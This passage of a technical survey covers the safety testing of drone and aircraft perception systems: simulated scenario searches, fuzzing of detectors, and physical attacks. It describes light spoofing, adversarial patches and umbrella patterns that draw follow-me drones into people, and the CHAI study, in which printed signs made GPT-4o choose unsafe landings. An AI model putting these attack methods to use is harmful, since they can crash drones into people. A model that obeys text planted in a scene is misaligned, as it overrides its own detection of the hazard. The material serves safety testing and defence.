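In the left turn, one missed detection out of 390 and an average position error of 6 cm were enough to cause a collision. Most of the errors the search found scored higher than 99% of the real detector's results on test data. Simple lane following was the exception, with a score of only 0.81 and nearly a third of the detections missing.

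The errors were concentrated around the times when the car was close to the vehicle it hit. The search left detections of uninvolved vehicles almost perfect, which kept the average score high. An aircraft often encounters only one other aircraft, so detections of uninvolved traffic would raise the score less, but accurate detections during the less critical parts of the encounter could also keep it high. A detector that runs at eight images per second processes 960 images in a two-minute encounter. If it misses the intruder throughout the last second in which a turn would still help, it fails on eight images, less than 1% of the total. A score for the seconds before the latest safe turn would reveal this failure better than a score for the whole encounter.

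Before the search, Sadeghi and colleagues tuned the system until 100 random samples of typical detector errors caused no collision in any of the five manoeuvres. By the calculation used for the 400 taxi runs, the failure rate in each manoeuvre could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

The failures seem to occupy small regions. When Sadeghi and colleagues added random changes to the errors they had found, the collisions soon disappeared, while the perception scores stayed high for longer. Yet under their statistical model of the detector, these errors were fairly likely, in the 95th to 99th percentile compared with the detector's results on test data. As with adaptive stress testing, the likelihood of single failures does not give the overall chance of a collision, so it cannot show whether that chance exceeds a given safety limit.

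## How can small changes to the simulated world produce hard test flights?

No camera produces the pixel patterns used in the taxi experiment, because natural disturbances such as rain, glare and dirt alter images differently. Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2020) argue in *SADA* that pixel attacks are less likely to occur naturally than changes in viewpoint, lighting or the layout of the surroundings. Theau and Ducoffe chose to test roll and contrast for much the same reason.

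Optimised noise is still useful as a measuring tool. If noise of two brightness steps makes a detector miss the runway in one picture, but it takes ten steps in another, the first picture leaves much less margin for haze or dirt. A proof that no change within δ is harmful also covers every natural disturbance of that size, whatever its pattern. The taxi search used artificial noise but pointed to a real feature of the taxiway, the gap between two painted dashes.

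Natural changes, such as a shadow or 5° of roll, are often much larger than the δ in such a proof. An engineer also learns little about which weather to avoid from a failure that needs an optimised pattern. Testers therefore also search among changes to the simulated world, such as an obstacle moved a few metres to the side, a lower sun, some fog, a different camera angle or a slightly different path for another aircraft.

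### The search loop

The tester begins with a list of parameters and a range for each. Schmidt and Pretschner (2022) call such a list a logical scenario in *StellaUAV*, a tool for testing drones in simulation. One of their examples combines light rain with fog that limits visibility to between 200 and 1,000 m. Choosing one value from each range, such as 430 m of visibility, gives a concrete scenario, which is one test flight.

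A program picks the values, rejects or penalises combinations that break the validity rules, builds the scene in a simulator and flies the drone through it. It then computes a score from the recorded flight. StellaUAV uses

f(p) = minₜ [d(p, t) − s(p, t)]

where p is the list of parameter values, d the distance to the nearest obstacle at time t, and s the required distance. A negative score is an avoidance failure. Suppose the required distance is 1 m, and the drone passes a wall at 1.3 m in one scene and at 4 m in another. Both flights are safe, but the scores of 0.3 and 3 tell the program which scene to vary next. If moving the wall by half a metre brings the drone to within 0.8 m, the score becomes −0.2 and the search has found a failure.

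The ranges in such a search can be wide, so the result need not be a small change. A tester who wants one can add a perturbation budget in physical units:

|pᵢ − pᵢ⁰| ≤ κᵢ

Here pᵢ⁰ is the value in a flight known to be safe, and κᵢ is the largest change allowed, such as 2 m for an obstacle's position or 5° for the camera's angle. Most of the drone searches below limit only the ranges.

### Choosing the next candidate

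Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenes and creates new ones from the best. StellaUAV's standard algorithm, NSGA-II, repeatedly draws two scenes and keeps the better one as a parent. It mixes the parameter values of two parents, makes small random changes to the result, and simulates the new scene. With 100 scenes per population and 500 simulated flights per search, the algorithm has only five populations in which to improve.

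Reinforcement learning builds a scene through choices that earn a reward. Javadi and Birchler (2025), in *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition*, combined Q-learning with an upper confidence bound to place obstacles in a drone's path. The bound gives a bonus to choices that have seldom been tried, as the tree search in the taxi experiment did.

A learned generator tries to reproduce the whole range of failing scenes. Hamdi and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks that train against each other. They first simulated scenes with random parameters and kept the 100 with the worst scores, a set S. The generator G turns random numbers z into new parameter lists, and the discriminator D tries to tell these from the lists in S:

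min_G max_D E_{μ∈S}[log D(μ)] + E_z[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average and μ for a list of parameters. The generator improves until the discriminator can no longer distinguish its scenes from the real failures. After that, each new candidate takes almost no computation to produce, although the tester still has to simulate it.

They tried this on a drone-racing system in which one network turns camera images into waypoints and a conventional controller flies to them. Three to five points on the ground defined the course, and the program spaced gates evenly along it. A race counted as a failure if the drone passed no more than 70% of the gates. Each method learned from 1,000 random courses per type and then generated 100 new ones. The table gives the share of these that made the drone fail.

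| Method | 3 points | 4 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random courses | 22% | 30% | 16% |
| Single normal distribution fitted to the failures | 49% | 56% | 29% |
| Gaussian process regression | 74% | 94% | 44% |
| Generator | 42% | 94% | 86% |
| Generator with boosting | 86% | 98% | 92% |

Gaussian process regression predicts the score of an untried course from its similarity to simulated ones. It did better than the plain generator on the simplest courses but much worse on those with five points, which suggests that a learned generator is more useful when there are more parameters to vary. Boosting adds the courses proposed by an earlier generator, and their scores, to the next generator's training data, so part of its advantage comes from extra simulated races.

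The failing courses had very sharp turns. Three points cannot produce such turns, so the generator placed the gates in those courses very close together. These failures show the racing drone's limits, but a hairpin course is not a small perturbation of an easy one.

The simulated flights also take time upfront. At two minutes each, a set of 1,000 takes 33 hours on one computer, and the tester has to repeat at least part of the set after changing the drone's software. An evolutionary search needs fewer flights to find its first failure, but it produces only the scenes it tried along the way. A diffusion model or a language model could replace the generator, but the program would still have to check that each scene is valid and simulate a flight through it.

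### Tests in the neighbourhood of a recorded flight

*Simulation-based Test Case Generation for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Khatiri, Panichella and Tonella, 2023) proposes starting from real flights, because a tester who invents a scene cannot be sure that a drone would ever encounter anything like it. The paper's tool, SURREAL, reproduces a logged flight in the simulator and then changes the scene until the flight becomes dangerous.

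SURREAL searches for a scene in which the simulated drone, flying its mission autonomously, follows the recorded path. Replaying the logged commands is not enough to reproduce that path, because the simulated drone differs from the real one in weight, motor power and sensor accuracy, and the logs don't include every gust of wind.

The real flight took place in an empty car park. A quadcopter running PX4 with PX4-Avoidance climbed to 3 m, flew around a 2.5 by 12 by 2.5 m cargo container to a waypoint about 20 m away, and landed. The search received no information about the container's size or position. It placed a 3 m cube near the direct route, then adjusted its position, dimensions and rotation.

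To compare the simulated path with the recorded one, it used dynamic time warping, which matches the points of two paths even if one drone flew more slowly than the other. The total cost of matching the first i points of path s to the first j points of path t is

D[i, j] = d(sᵢ, tⱼ) + min{D[i − 1, j], D[i, j − 1], D[i − 1, j − 1]}

where d is the distance between two points. The three options in the bracket advance along one path, along the other, or along both. A drone that hovers for a moment adds several points at one place, and the formula matches them all to the same point on the other path.

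The search changes one property at a time. It moves the box 4 m one way and 4 m the other, simulates both scenes and keeps the better position. It halves the step if both positions are worse than the current one, and doubles it after several successful moves in the same direction. For example, if the best position is 6.2 m away, the search goes to 4 m, then to 8 m, halves its step to 2 m and arrives at 6 m.

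Khatiri and colleagues ran the search ten times from each of two starting positions. The largest gap between the simulated and recorded paths fell from 6.87 m to 1.14 m on average for one starting position, and from 2.25 m to 1.05 m for the other. The final warping distances were 63 and 59. Repeated simulations of one unchanged scene differed from each other by an average of 58.5 by the same measure, so the match was about as close as the simulator's randomness allows.

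The boxes that produced these paths differed across the ten runs, so the method reproduces the path but only approximates the scene. This matters for the next step because, if the box differs from the real container, the simulated drone may react to an additional obstacle differently than the real drone would.

### How a second building caused crashes

The search for crashes started from a simulated flight, not from the car-park recording, so the published experiments do not apply both halves of the method to the same real flight. The simulated drone climbed to 10 m, flew to a waypoint about 50 m away and returned. A box of 8 by 5 by 20 m, representing a small building, stood on the direct route, and the drone passed it at a safe distance of about 3.4 m. Khatiri and colleagues added a second box of the same size 15 m to the right, where it had no effect on the flight, and allowed the program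 only to move it.

The program minimised

F = min_q Σₒ d(q, o) + 2 · min_{q,o} d(q, o)

where q runs over the points of the flight path and o over the obstacles. The second term is the closest approach to any obstacle. The first is the smallest combined distance to all obstacles from a single point, and it keeps the search moving when the closest approach does not change. As long as the second box is too far away to affect the path, moving it 4 m nearer leaves the closest approach at 3.4 m, but the combined distance falls, so the program knows that it is going the right way.

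For each candidate scene, the program ran ten simulations and used the worst one. All ten repetitions of the search ended with a scene in which the drone crashed at least once. Each repetition took an average of 37 candidates and roughly four hours, at about six and a half minutes per candidate. In the final scenes, the drone crashed in 25% of simulations and came within 1.5 m of an obstacle in 84%, including the crashes.

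In the best solution, the second box had moved almost 8 m to the left. That is a moderate change to a 50 m route, but much coarser than a few brightness steps. Moving the boxes still closer together made the flight safe again, because the drone then always went around the left side of the first box. The dangerous positions lie between those where the drone ignores the second box and those where it clearly has to avoid both. At these positions, the drone's route varied from run to run. ACAS Xu's advisories switch at similar boundaries.

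A tester who flew a scene only once would have had a one-in-four chance of seeing a crash. Ten runs raise the chance of seeing at least one to about 94%.

### Static and moving obstacles

StellaUAV varies more of the surroundings, including the landform, wind, fog, and the number, shape and size of the obstacles. The obstacles can also move, but only in a straight line between two points. Schmidt and Pretschner tested PX4's obstacle avoidance in 32 logical scenarios, which they chose so that every pair of parameter values occurred together in at least one. This selection could still miss a failure that needs three particular values at once. The required distance was 1 m, the autopilot's default.

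NSGA-II was run three times on each scenario, with 500 simulated flights per run. It found violations in 27 scenarios, all with at least one moving obstacle, and none in the other five, which had only static obstacles. Across the 27 scenarios, the average number of violations per run ranged from 3 to 243. The search returns to regions where it has already found violations, so these counts are not failure rates.

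Schmidt and Pretschner concluded that the drone handled static obstacles rather well but had problems with moving ones. Their further tests weakened the conclusion about static obstacles. They compared NSGA-II, particle swarm optimisation and Bayesian optimisation, alone and in sequences where each algorithm started from the best scenes found by the previous one. One sequence found violations in a logical scenario that had seemed safe when tested with NSGA-II. A year later, Khatiri and colleagues produced crashes with two static boxes, which also counts against the conclusion, although their mission and obstacles were different.

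In her dissertation, *Testing the Safe Behavior of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles with Scenario-Based Testing*, Schmidt (2023) reports that even the best-performing algorithm missed several situations that could reveal faults. Running several algorithms is the obvious remedy, but it is slow. Comparing 15 algorithms and sequences on five scenarios, with 500 two-minute flights each, would take 52 days for a single repetition if the flights ran one after another.

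### The UAV Testing Competition

A competition has compared test generators for drones since 2024. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition, held by the Search-Based and Fuzz Testing workshop (SBFT). The International Conference on Software Testing, Verification and Validation (ICST) joined for 2025, and the two venues rank their entries separately. Under both venues' rules, the system under test is PX4-Avoidance. Each entry is a program that places static obstacles on the drone's path to try to cause a crash or an unsafe flight.

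The competition counts a flight as dangerous if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. This is stricter than the 1 m that Schmidt and Pretschner took from the autopilot's settings, so flying 1.2 m from an obstacle would count as dangerous in the competition but not in StellaUAV. The ICST evaluation used three case studies, and Khatiri, Zohdinasab and colleagues (2025), in *ICST 2025 UAV testing competition*, published the tests that each tool generated, with the scores and rankings. The ICST programme lists three tools: Evolv-1, PALM and the Q-learning entry TGen-UQ.

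Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, state that their generator won both 2025 competitions overall. It exploits the drone planner's tendency to choose paths that point towards the goal, and does not evolve scenes or learn from earlier ones. The generator places a box 2 m wide across the route, with a third of its length on one side and two thirds on the other. The drone goes around the short side, turns back towards the goal and meets a second, longer box at right angles to the first, so it has to fly an S-shaped path close to both. The generator picks the first box's size, angle and position at random, within limits that keep it inside the permitted area.

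To save time, Shrinah and Eder built a simplified simulator around the original planner. It creates the planner's depth data from the scene but replaces the flight controller and the drone's dynamics with a few rules, such as a top speed of 3 m/s and a maximum turn rate of 13.5° per second. The planner takes about 8 ms to make each decision, and the simplified simulator then moves the clock forward by 100 ms without waiting, so it runs about ten times as fast as the full simulator. Only scenes that look dangerous in the simplified simulator are then tested in the full one.

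Screening scenes in a fast simulator first can uncover more failures in the same computing time. Suppose one random scene in ten is dangerous, the fast simulator flags scenes at the same rate, and half of its warnings are correct. Without screening, 200 full simulations find 20 failures. If ten fast simulations take as long as one full simulation, then finding one flagged scene and testing it fully takes as long as two full simulations. The same computing time therefore covers 100 flagged scenes and finds 50 failures. However, screening misses any failure that does not appear under the fast simulator's simplified dynamics.

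A hand-made pattern with random variation can evidently compete with general search methods when the tester understands the planner. It may be less useful against a different planner, whose weakness could lie elsewhere. PX4-Avoidance plans with a hand-written algorithm, so the competition's results are better evidence about how to generate tests than about learned avoidance systems. The loop needs only the flight path, so a tester could replace the planner with a learned policy.

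ICST announced a 2026 edition of the competition, with submissions due on 20 February and the conference in Daejeon from 18 to 22 May. Entries could again compete at either venue. The organisers asked for diverse tests and said they would count large deviations from the flight path as well as crashes. They planned a report for each venue, but the 2026 winners do not yet appear to be widely known.

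### Changing what the camera records

For perception networks, the scene's appearance matters as much as its geometry. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) used the VerifAI toolkit to test Boeing's TaxiNet network in a closed loop. The researchers described runway scenes in Scenic, a language in which a short program defines a probability distribution over scenes. VerifAI sampled scenes from this distribution, ran them in the X-Plane simulator and searched for conditions in which the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. The researchers sorted the failures by cause, confirmed the causes with further targeted tests, and retrained the network, which eliminated several of the failures and improved taxiing overall. Failures are much easier to diagnose this way than with pixel noise, because possible causes such as the time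 of day are already named parameters.

Hamdi and colleagues applied their generator to the YOLOv3 detector in an open-loop test. They rendered single objects from 12 classes, including aeroplanes, and varied eight properties, such as the direction of the light and the position of the camera. Averaged over the classes, the detector failed on 46% of the images with random settings and 81% with settings from the boosted generator. Views from above the front or rear caused most of the failures. The high failure rate with random settings means that the rendered objects were already hard to recognise, so the generator's settings less than doubled the rate.

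In a rendered scene, the correct answer is known because the program placed the object there. With altered photographs, somebody would normally have to label each new image. Testers can avoid this by combining fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of altered inputs, with metamorphic relations, which state how each alteration should affect the output. For example, adding rain to an image should leave the detected cars where they were, and rotating the image should rotate their positions by the same angle. A tester can then find errors by comparing the outputs for the original and altered images, without knowing the correct output for either.

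Dai, Wang and colleagues presented such a test in *Fuzzing on Target Detection System of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* at the ICAS aeronautics congress in 2024. In each of 30 repetitions, they took 100 drone photographs from VisDrone and altered each one twice under each of seven relations, giving 200 images per relation. The table lists the average number of those 200 images that broke each relation.

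| Alteration | YOLOv5 | YOLOv7 |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 73 | 119 |
| Cloud and fog | 150 | 130 |
| Rain | 121 | 175 |
| Falling snow | 162 | 175 |
| Snow on the ground | 125 | 100 |
| Rotation | 122 | 166 |
| Motion blur | 146 | 157 |

Dai and colleagues conclude that the detectors handle brightness changes well and snowfall badly, which holds for YOLOv5. For YOLOv7, however, snow on the ground caused the fewest failures, and rain caused as many as falling snow. The detectors broke the relations on 64% and 73% of all altered images. Such high rates make it hard to tell serious failures from trivial ones, especially since Dai and colleagues do not say how much the detections may differ before a relation counts as broken.

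The method can report false failures and miss real ones. If simulated snow covers a car completely, the detector is right not to report it, but the relation counts this as a failure. If the detector misses a pedestrian in both the original and the altered image, the outputs agree and the test doesn't catch the error. The second case is probably common here, because the detectors' average precision on the unaltered test images was only 25.7% and 29.4%. Retraining on the failing images raised these scores to 27.8% and 31.3%, but those images were altered versions of photographs from the same test set, so some of the gain may come from training the networks on scenes they were later tested on.

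### Impossible scenes, repeated failures and simulator faults

A search that rewards collisions will produce unavoidable ones if the rules allow it. StellaUAV limits the speed of moving obstacles and keeps them away from the take-off and landing areas. A rough calculation can set the speed limit. Suppose a drone notices an obstacle 15 m away, needs to move 4 m sideways to keep its distance, and can move sideways at 3 m/s. The move takes 1.33 seconds, so the drone can't keep its distance from an obstacle approaching faster than about 11 m/s, even if it reacts at once.

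A multicopter can stop and hover, so static obstacles are less of a problem for it, but the mission may still be impossible if they leave no gap. Shrinah and Eder place their second box far enough from the first for the planner to find a route. In the crash scenes of Khatiri and colleagues, the same drone stayed more than 1.5 m from the obstacles in 16% of the simulations, which shows that a safe flight was possible. If no run succeeds, the tester could give a slower planner perfect knowledge of the scene and see whether it finds a route.

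Many of the failures may also be duplicates. A program that has found one dangerous gap can shift a box by 10 cm fifty times and report fifty failing tests. The call for the 2026 competition addresses this by asking for diverse tests. Learned generators have a related fault called mode collapse, in which the network keeps producing nearly the same output. Hamdi and colleagues checked for it by measuring how much each parameter varied, plotting the generated scenes, and comparing them with the most similar scenes in the training data. For complete flights, dynamic time warping could be used to compare paths, and tests could be counted as one if their paths differ no more than those from repeated runs of a single scene.

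Tests with different parameters can expose the same fault. In the drone races, a left hairpin and a right hairpin would have very different parameters, but the drone may fail at both for the same reason. Sorting failures by cause, as the TaxiNet researchers did, takes more work but gives the designers a list of things to repair.

Some failures come from the simulator. Khatiri and colleagues name the timing of parallel processes as one source of randomness, so an overloaded machine could delay the planner and cause a crash that has nothing to do with the scene. Schmidt and Pretschner ran every simulation in an isolated container to reduce such side effects. Repeating a test helps to separate reliable failures from accidents of timing, but a few repeats are not enough to dismiss a failure, because a scene that causes a crash in a quarter of runs will still pass five runs in a row about 24%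 of the time.

Simulators also leave out some conditions that can cause failures. Gazebo, which StellaUAV uses, can simulate fog and wind but not rain, temperature or cloud. Schmidt and Pretschner's example of a logical scenario includes rain, but the rain was never simulated, so no search in that simulator could have found a failure caused by it.

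## Do the failures found in computation occur in real flight?

Nearly all the failures described so far happened on stored images or in simulators, where a program can write altered values straight into a network's input. In flight, a change has to pass through the air, lens, image sensor and the drone's image processing before reaching the network. The taxi experiment skipped these steps by perturbing the shrunken 8 by 16 picture directly. A few research groups have tested patterns, lights and signs on real hardware. Some of these tests stopped a drone in flight, pushed it off course or brought it within half a metre of a person, but none used a change too faint to see.

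### What the camera loses

A slight blur can remove most of a computed perturbation's effect before the image reaches the detector. For the linear detector with 10,000 pixels, suppose that the signs of the weights vary randomly from one pixel to the next. If the blur replaces every 2 by 2 block of pixels with its average, neighbouring changes partly cancel and only about a quarter of the effect survives. The perturbation that lowered the confidence from 0.62 to 0.43 now lowers it only to 0.57, so the detector still reports the object.

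Movement weakens the pattern more. If the pattern shifts sideways by one pixel, the model multiplies each change by the wrong weight, and the pattern has no more effect than random noise. For the 1,024-pixel landing camera with a 60° field of view, a turn of about 0.06° causes this shift. An aircraft turning at 3° per second turns that far in a fiftieth of a second.

Real networks probably lose less, because they also respond to larger shapes. But any network loses fine detail with distance. A pattern 1 m wide spans about 44 pixels in that camera's image at 20 m and nine at 100 m, and details smaller than a pixel merge into their average colour. Seen from 60° to the side, the pattern looks half as wide. Printers reproduce colours inexactly, and a passing cloud changes the brightness by far more than two steps out of 255. If the drone compresses its video, the compression discards detail that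 people hardly notice, which is what an imperceptible perturbation consists of.

### Optimising over many views

A designer can prepare a pattern for these losses by simulating them during the optimisation:

minimise E_T[J(θ, T(x, A), l)]

A is the pattern, and l is the wrong output that the designer wants. T places the pattern in the image x at a random distance, angle and lighting, and E_T is the average over such views. In each round, the program draws a batch of views, computes the gradient for each, and changes the pattern in the direction that brings the output closer to l on average. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, 2026), a study of person-following drones, credits this technique, called expectation over transformation, to Athalye and colleagues.

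The average also explains why patterns that survive are usually visible. Suppose a fixed pattern has to fool the linear detector at 100 different alignments, because nobody knows exactly where it will appear in the image. A change that helps at one alignment often hurts at another. The best compromise keeps only about 8% of the effect of a perfectly aligned pattern, so hiding the object takes about 16 brightness steps per pixel instead of 1.25. A patch whose pixels can go from mid-grey to black or white can achieve the same effect by covering about an eighth of the region.

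### False obstacles made of light

Some of the earliest flight tests used light instead of a printed pattern. Many drones measure distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The software finds the same object in both images and calculates its distance z:

z = f · b / (pₗ − pᵣ)

Here f is the focal length in pixels, b the distance between the lenses, and pₗ − pᵣ the difference between the object's horizontal positions in the two images. With f = 700 and b = 0.12 m, an object 8 m away has a difference of 10.5 pixels. If the software wrongly matches two bright spots 84 pixels apart, it calculates a distance of 1 m, and the drone brakes for an obstacle that is not there.

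In *DoubleStar*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) caused such false matches by shining lights at the cameras of a DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2, a commercial drone. They also calculated the expected false distance. The table gives the expected and actual false distances for one arrangement of the lights.

| Distance from lights to drone | Calculated false distance | Measured at night | Measured by day |
|---|---|---|---|
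| 2 m | 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.5–1 m |
| 4 m | 0.5–1 m | 0.5–1 m | 0.5–1.5 m |
| 6 m | 0.5 m | 0.5–1 m | 1–2 m |
| 8 m | 1 m | 0.5–1 m | no effect |
| 10 m | 1 m | no effect | no effect |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that most of the measurements match the calculation. Their conclusion holds for this arrangement at night up to 8 m. For another arrangement, the calculated distance to the false obstacle was 1 m with the lights 4 to 8 m away, but the drone measured 10.5 to 16 m at night. An obstacle that far away would not have triggered the drone's avoidance system, which reacts only to obstacles closer than 6 m. The calculation also ignores how light weakens with distance, so it predicts false obstacles at ranges where the real camera detected none.

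A third arrangement of the lights produced false obstacles that appeared less than 6 m away. It worked from up to 13 m at night and 7 m by day. In simulation, Zhou and colleagues could steer a drone's path in detail, but the effects in real flight were coarser. The drone stopped even though the pilot was steering it forward, and in a mode that follows a person it drifted away or shook from side to side.

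The drone flew at only 1 m/s and 2 to 3 m above the ground. Rain, snow and wind did not prevent the effect, but high speed, high altitude or ambient light above 4,000 lux could. Full daylight usually exceeds 10,000 lux, so the daytime results apply to a dull day. The beams were bright, so the experiment provides little evidence about small perturbations, but it shows that a false alarm in a distance sensor can take control away from the pilot.

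### Patches carried by another drone

An attacker can keep an adversarial patch in a drone's view by carrying it on a second drone, whereas a patch on the ground stays where it is. *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023) proposed this and tested it on a public network and dataset. A second paper, *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, 2023), reports flights with two drones. The target was a very small drone that follows a person, using a network that estimates the person's position from greyscale images of 160 by 96 pixels. The patches were meant to make the network report a person wherever the attacker chose.

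Part of the gap between computation and hardware appeared before take-off, because the drone's small processor runs a version of the network with rounded weights. With one optimisation method, patches computed on the unrounded network missed the intended position by an average of 0.19 m when tested on the rounded network, compared with 0.05 m for patches computed on the rounded network itself. With the best method the two errors were almost equal, so the loss of accuracy depends on how the patch is optimised.

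In flight, the attacker tried to move the target along a path that swung up to 0.5 m to either side. When the target followed a person with no attacker present, its average distance from this path was 0.57 m. The distance fell to 0.47 m with only the attacking drone present, and to 0.34 m with both the drone and the person. Hanfeld and colleagues attribute part of the last reduction to the person's route, which happened to bring the target closer to the path.

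These averages are weak evidence of control. A drone that hovered at the middle of the path would have been only about 0.25 to 0.32 m from the intended position on average, depending on how the speed varied along the path. The flights show that a patch can distract a real drone from the person it is following, but not that an attacker can steer it precisely. Air resistance on the patch also kept the attacking drone slow.

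### How a wrong size becomes an approach

Many person-following drones estimate distance from how large the person appears in the camera image. The operator selects a person, and a tracking network draws a box around that person in each new image. The drone flies forward when the box shrinks and backward when it grows.

At the landing camera's resolution, a person 1.7 m tall is about 126 pixels high at 12 m. If the network puts its box around something only half as tall, the box is 63 pixels high, as if the person had moved away to 24 m, and the drone flies forward until the box is 126 pixels high again. The drone stops at 6 m if the box always covers half of the person's height. If the box covers a shrinking fraction of the person as the drone gets closer, it may never reach 126 pixels, in which case the drone keeps flying toward the person.

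Xie and colleagues produced this error with patterns printed on an umbrella, which the person being followed opens towards the drone. For tracking networks, they made an ordinary pattern that shrinks the box and a progressive one that shrinks it further as the drone approaches.

They first tested the patterns on recorded video with four networks. The score is the average success rate over a range of limits on box size and network confidence. Progressive patterns scored 53.6%, ordinary ones 33.9%, and an umbrella showing a picture of the person being followed 36.0%. When both the person and the place were new, the progressive patterns scored 34.0% and the picture 12.6%.

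The score uses the box's area, which is inversely proportional to the square of the drone's distance. If the box has half the expected area, the drone has to fly only to 71% of its original distance for the box to reach the expected area. Xie and colleagues suggest that a score of 50% could mean half the distance, but that overestimates the change.

The next tests used printed umbrellas and a real camera, but an experimenter carried the drone instead of flying it. Each trial started from one of seven distances between 6 and 12 m, and the experimenter moved the drone forward until the box regained its original size. For the two networks tested with both kinds of pattern, the progressive patterns brought the drone within 0.5 m in every trial. The ordinary patterns always brought it within 6 m but never within 0.5 m. These trials include the effects of real optics and printing, but not vibration,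 overshoot or the autopilot's own limits.

### Three commercial drones

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without access to their tracking software.

| Drone | Starting distance | Ended within 9 m | Ended within 6 m | Ended within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 80% |

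The last column is the paper's crash rate, which counts every flight that ended within arm's length of the umbrella, whether or not the drone struck anything. Xie and colleagues also report collisions, and in one demonstration the person hit the HoverAir with the umbrella once the drone was close enough. The 9 m limit is the range of a net gun, which they used to capture the DJI Mini 4 Pro. The 6 m limit is a working distance for light attacks like that of Zhou and colleagues.

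The DJI Mini 4 Pro never came within 0.5 m, but in one recorded flight it approached at 5 m/s forward and 2.5 m/s downward. At that combined speed, it would cover 12 m in about two seconds.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack a check on the tracking result that the DJI Mini 4 Pro has. Starting distance could also explain the difference, since the lighter drones had only about 1.5 m to cover. Ten flights are too few for a close comparison. At 95% confidence, the true crash rate could be between about 26% and 88% for the DJI Neo, and as high as 26% for the DJI Mini 4 Pro, which did not crash in ten flights. The paper gives no comparable rate for an ordinary umbrella, although screen recordings from the DJI Mini 4 Pro show its tracking box shrinking onto a small part of the pattern.

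Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it carried an ordinary pattern. The progressive patterns had done best in the hand-carried trials but transferred poorly. On stored video, they averaged 4.0% on networks other than the one they were made for, compared with 13.1% for ordinary patterns. The umbrella that worked on the commercial drones had the best transfer score, 18.2%. Its pattern looked somewhat like a standing person, which may explain why different networks identified it as the target.

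The pattern scored 18.2% on stored video but had rates of 60% and 80% in flight. The two measures cannot be compared directly, because the score includes very strict limits on the size of the box, while a drone in flight responds to any lasting error. But a tester who dismissed the pattern because of its low score would have missed these failures.

### Signs that a drone can read

In some experimental drones, a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and answers in text, helps choose the drone's actions. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a sign in the scene could change the model's decision. In the landing test, the model receives an image of two roofs, one empty and one crowded, and has to choose the safer one. The sign is on the crowded roof. A search program chose the sign's wording and colours by trying them on many images.

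They also printed signs for a small ground robot that was supposed to stop in front of an obstacle. The table gives the share of wrong decisions by two models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5.

| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, images used in the search | 0% | 68.1% | 15.5% | 66.4% |
| Landing, new images | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
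| Robot, printed sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot, printed sign beside it | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

Elsewhere, the paper gives the first GPT-4o result as 72.75% instead of 68.1%. The gap is smaller than the stated uncertainty of about seven percentage points.

Burbano and colleagues also ran the landing task in a closed loop in the AirSim drone simulator. The drone always landed on the clear roof when there was no sign, but with a sign it landed on the unsafe roof in 92% of runs, even though its height, viewing angle and the light kept changing. The unsafe roof held debris instead of people, so the higher rate may come from the different scene rather than the closed loop. The printed signs worked on a ground robot under real light and from different angles, but no real drone landed in the wrong place in this study.

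In the landing images, fitting signs to many views also made them less effective on the images used for fitting but more effective on new ones. Signs fitted to a single image fooled GPT-4o in 84% of cases on the images used for fitting and 48% on new ones. For signs fitted to many images together, the rates were about 73% on the images used for fitting and 71% on new ones.

A readable sign has strong contrast and a meaning that a person can also read, so it is not a small perturbation. Both the choice of words and the colours had a large effect. With well-chosen words, the signs misled GPT-4o in 25.5% of the landing images when the colours were plain and in 72.75% when the colours were optimised. A person would read both versions the same way, so the effect of colour does resemble the sensitivity of older networks to changes that should not matter.

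The results also suggest a kind of failure that perception tests would miss. In one robot trial, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the risk of hitting it, but cited the sign as evidence that it was safe to continue. Such explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answer. If this one does, the model detected the hazard and still made the wrong choice, so a perfect detector would not have prevented the error. A test for such a decision module therefore has to vary the text in the scene as well as the pixels, the weather and the obstacles.

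Conventional patches seem to be less effective than signs on these models. On a third model, LLaVA-1.6, a patch covering 5.5% of the landing image caused wrong choices in 10% of cases, and one covering 64% caused them in 40%. Burbano and colleagues did not report results for signs on that model, so the comparison is indirect. GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 date from 2024, and newer models may treat signs differently.

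### From consumer drones to certified aircraft

Results on consumer drones do not apply directly to certified aircraft with redundant sensors. The person-following drones appear to have estimated distance mainly from a camera image, and nothing stopped them when that image was misleading. An aircraft on approach can compare a camera's position estimate with satellite navigation and radio beams, which a pattern on the ground does not affect.

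Redundancy helps only if the sensors fail independently and the system compares them. Xie and colleagues tested a check that looks for implausible movements of the tracking box. It raised an alarm for 60.7% of their original attacks, but only 2.8% after they optimised the patterns to pass it. Another check, which also looks for a human body and its posture, raised an alarm for 52.4% of the adapted patterns, but also for 66.3% of ordinary umbrellas. Both checks used the same camera as the tracker, so a pattern could affect both the tracker and the check. Zhou and colleagues also report that their false obstacles got past the DJI drone's sensor fusion.

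A pattern must also be larger to work from farther away. The umbrellas worked well up to about 20 m. For a camera with the same resolution, a pattern 1 m wide at 20 m would have to be 50 m wide to look as large at 1 km. Few aircraft could carry one that wide, so this kind of failure is less likely in a mid-air encounter. A pattern would fit more easily on a runway. At 280 m from the threshold, the closest distance in the design domain of LARD 2.0, it would need to be 14 m wide, less than a third of the width of a 45 m runway.

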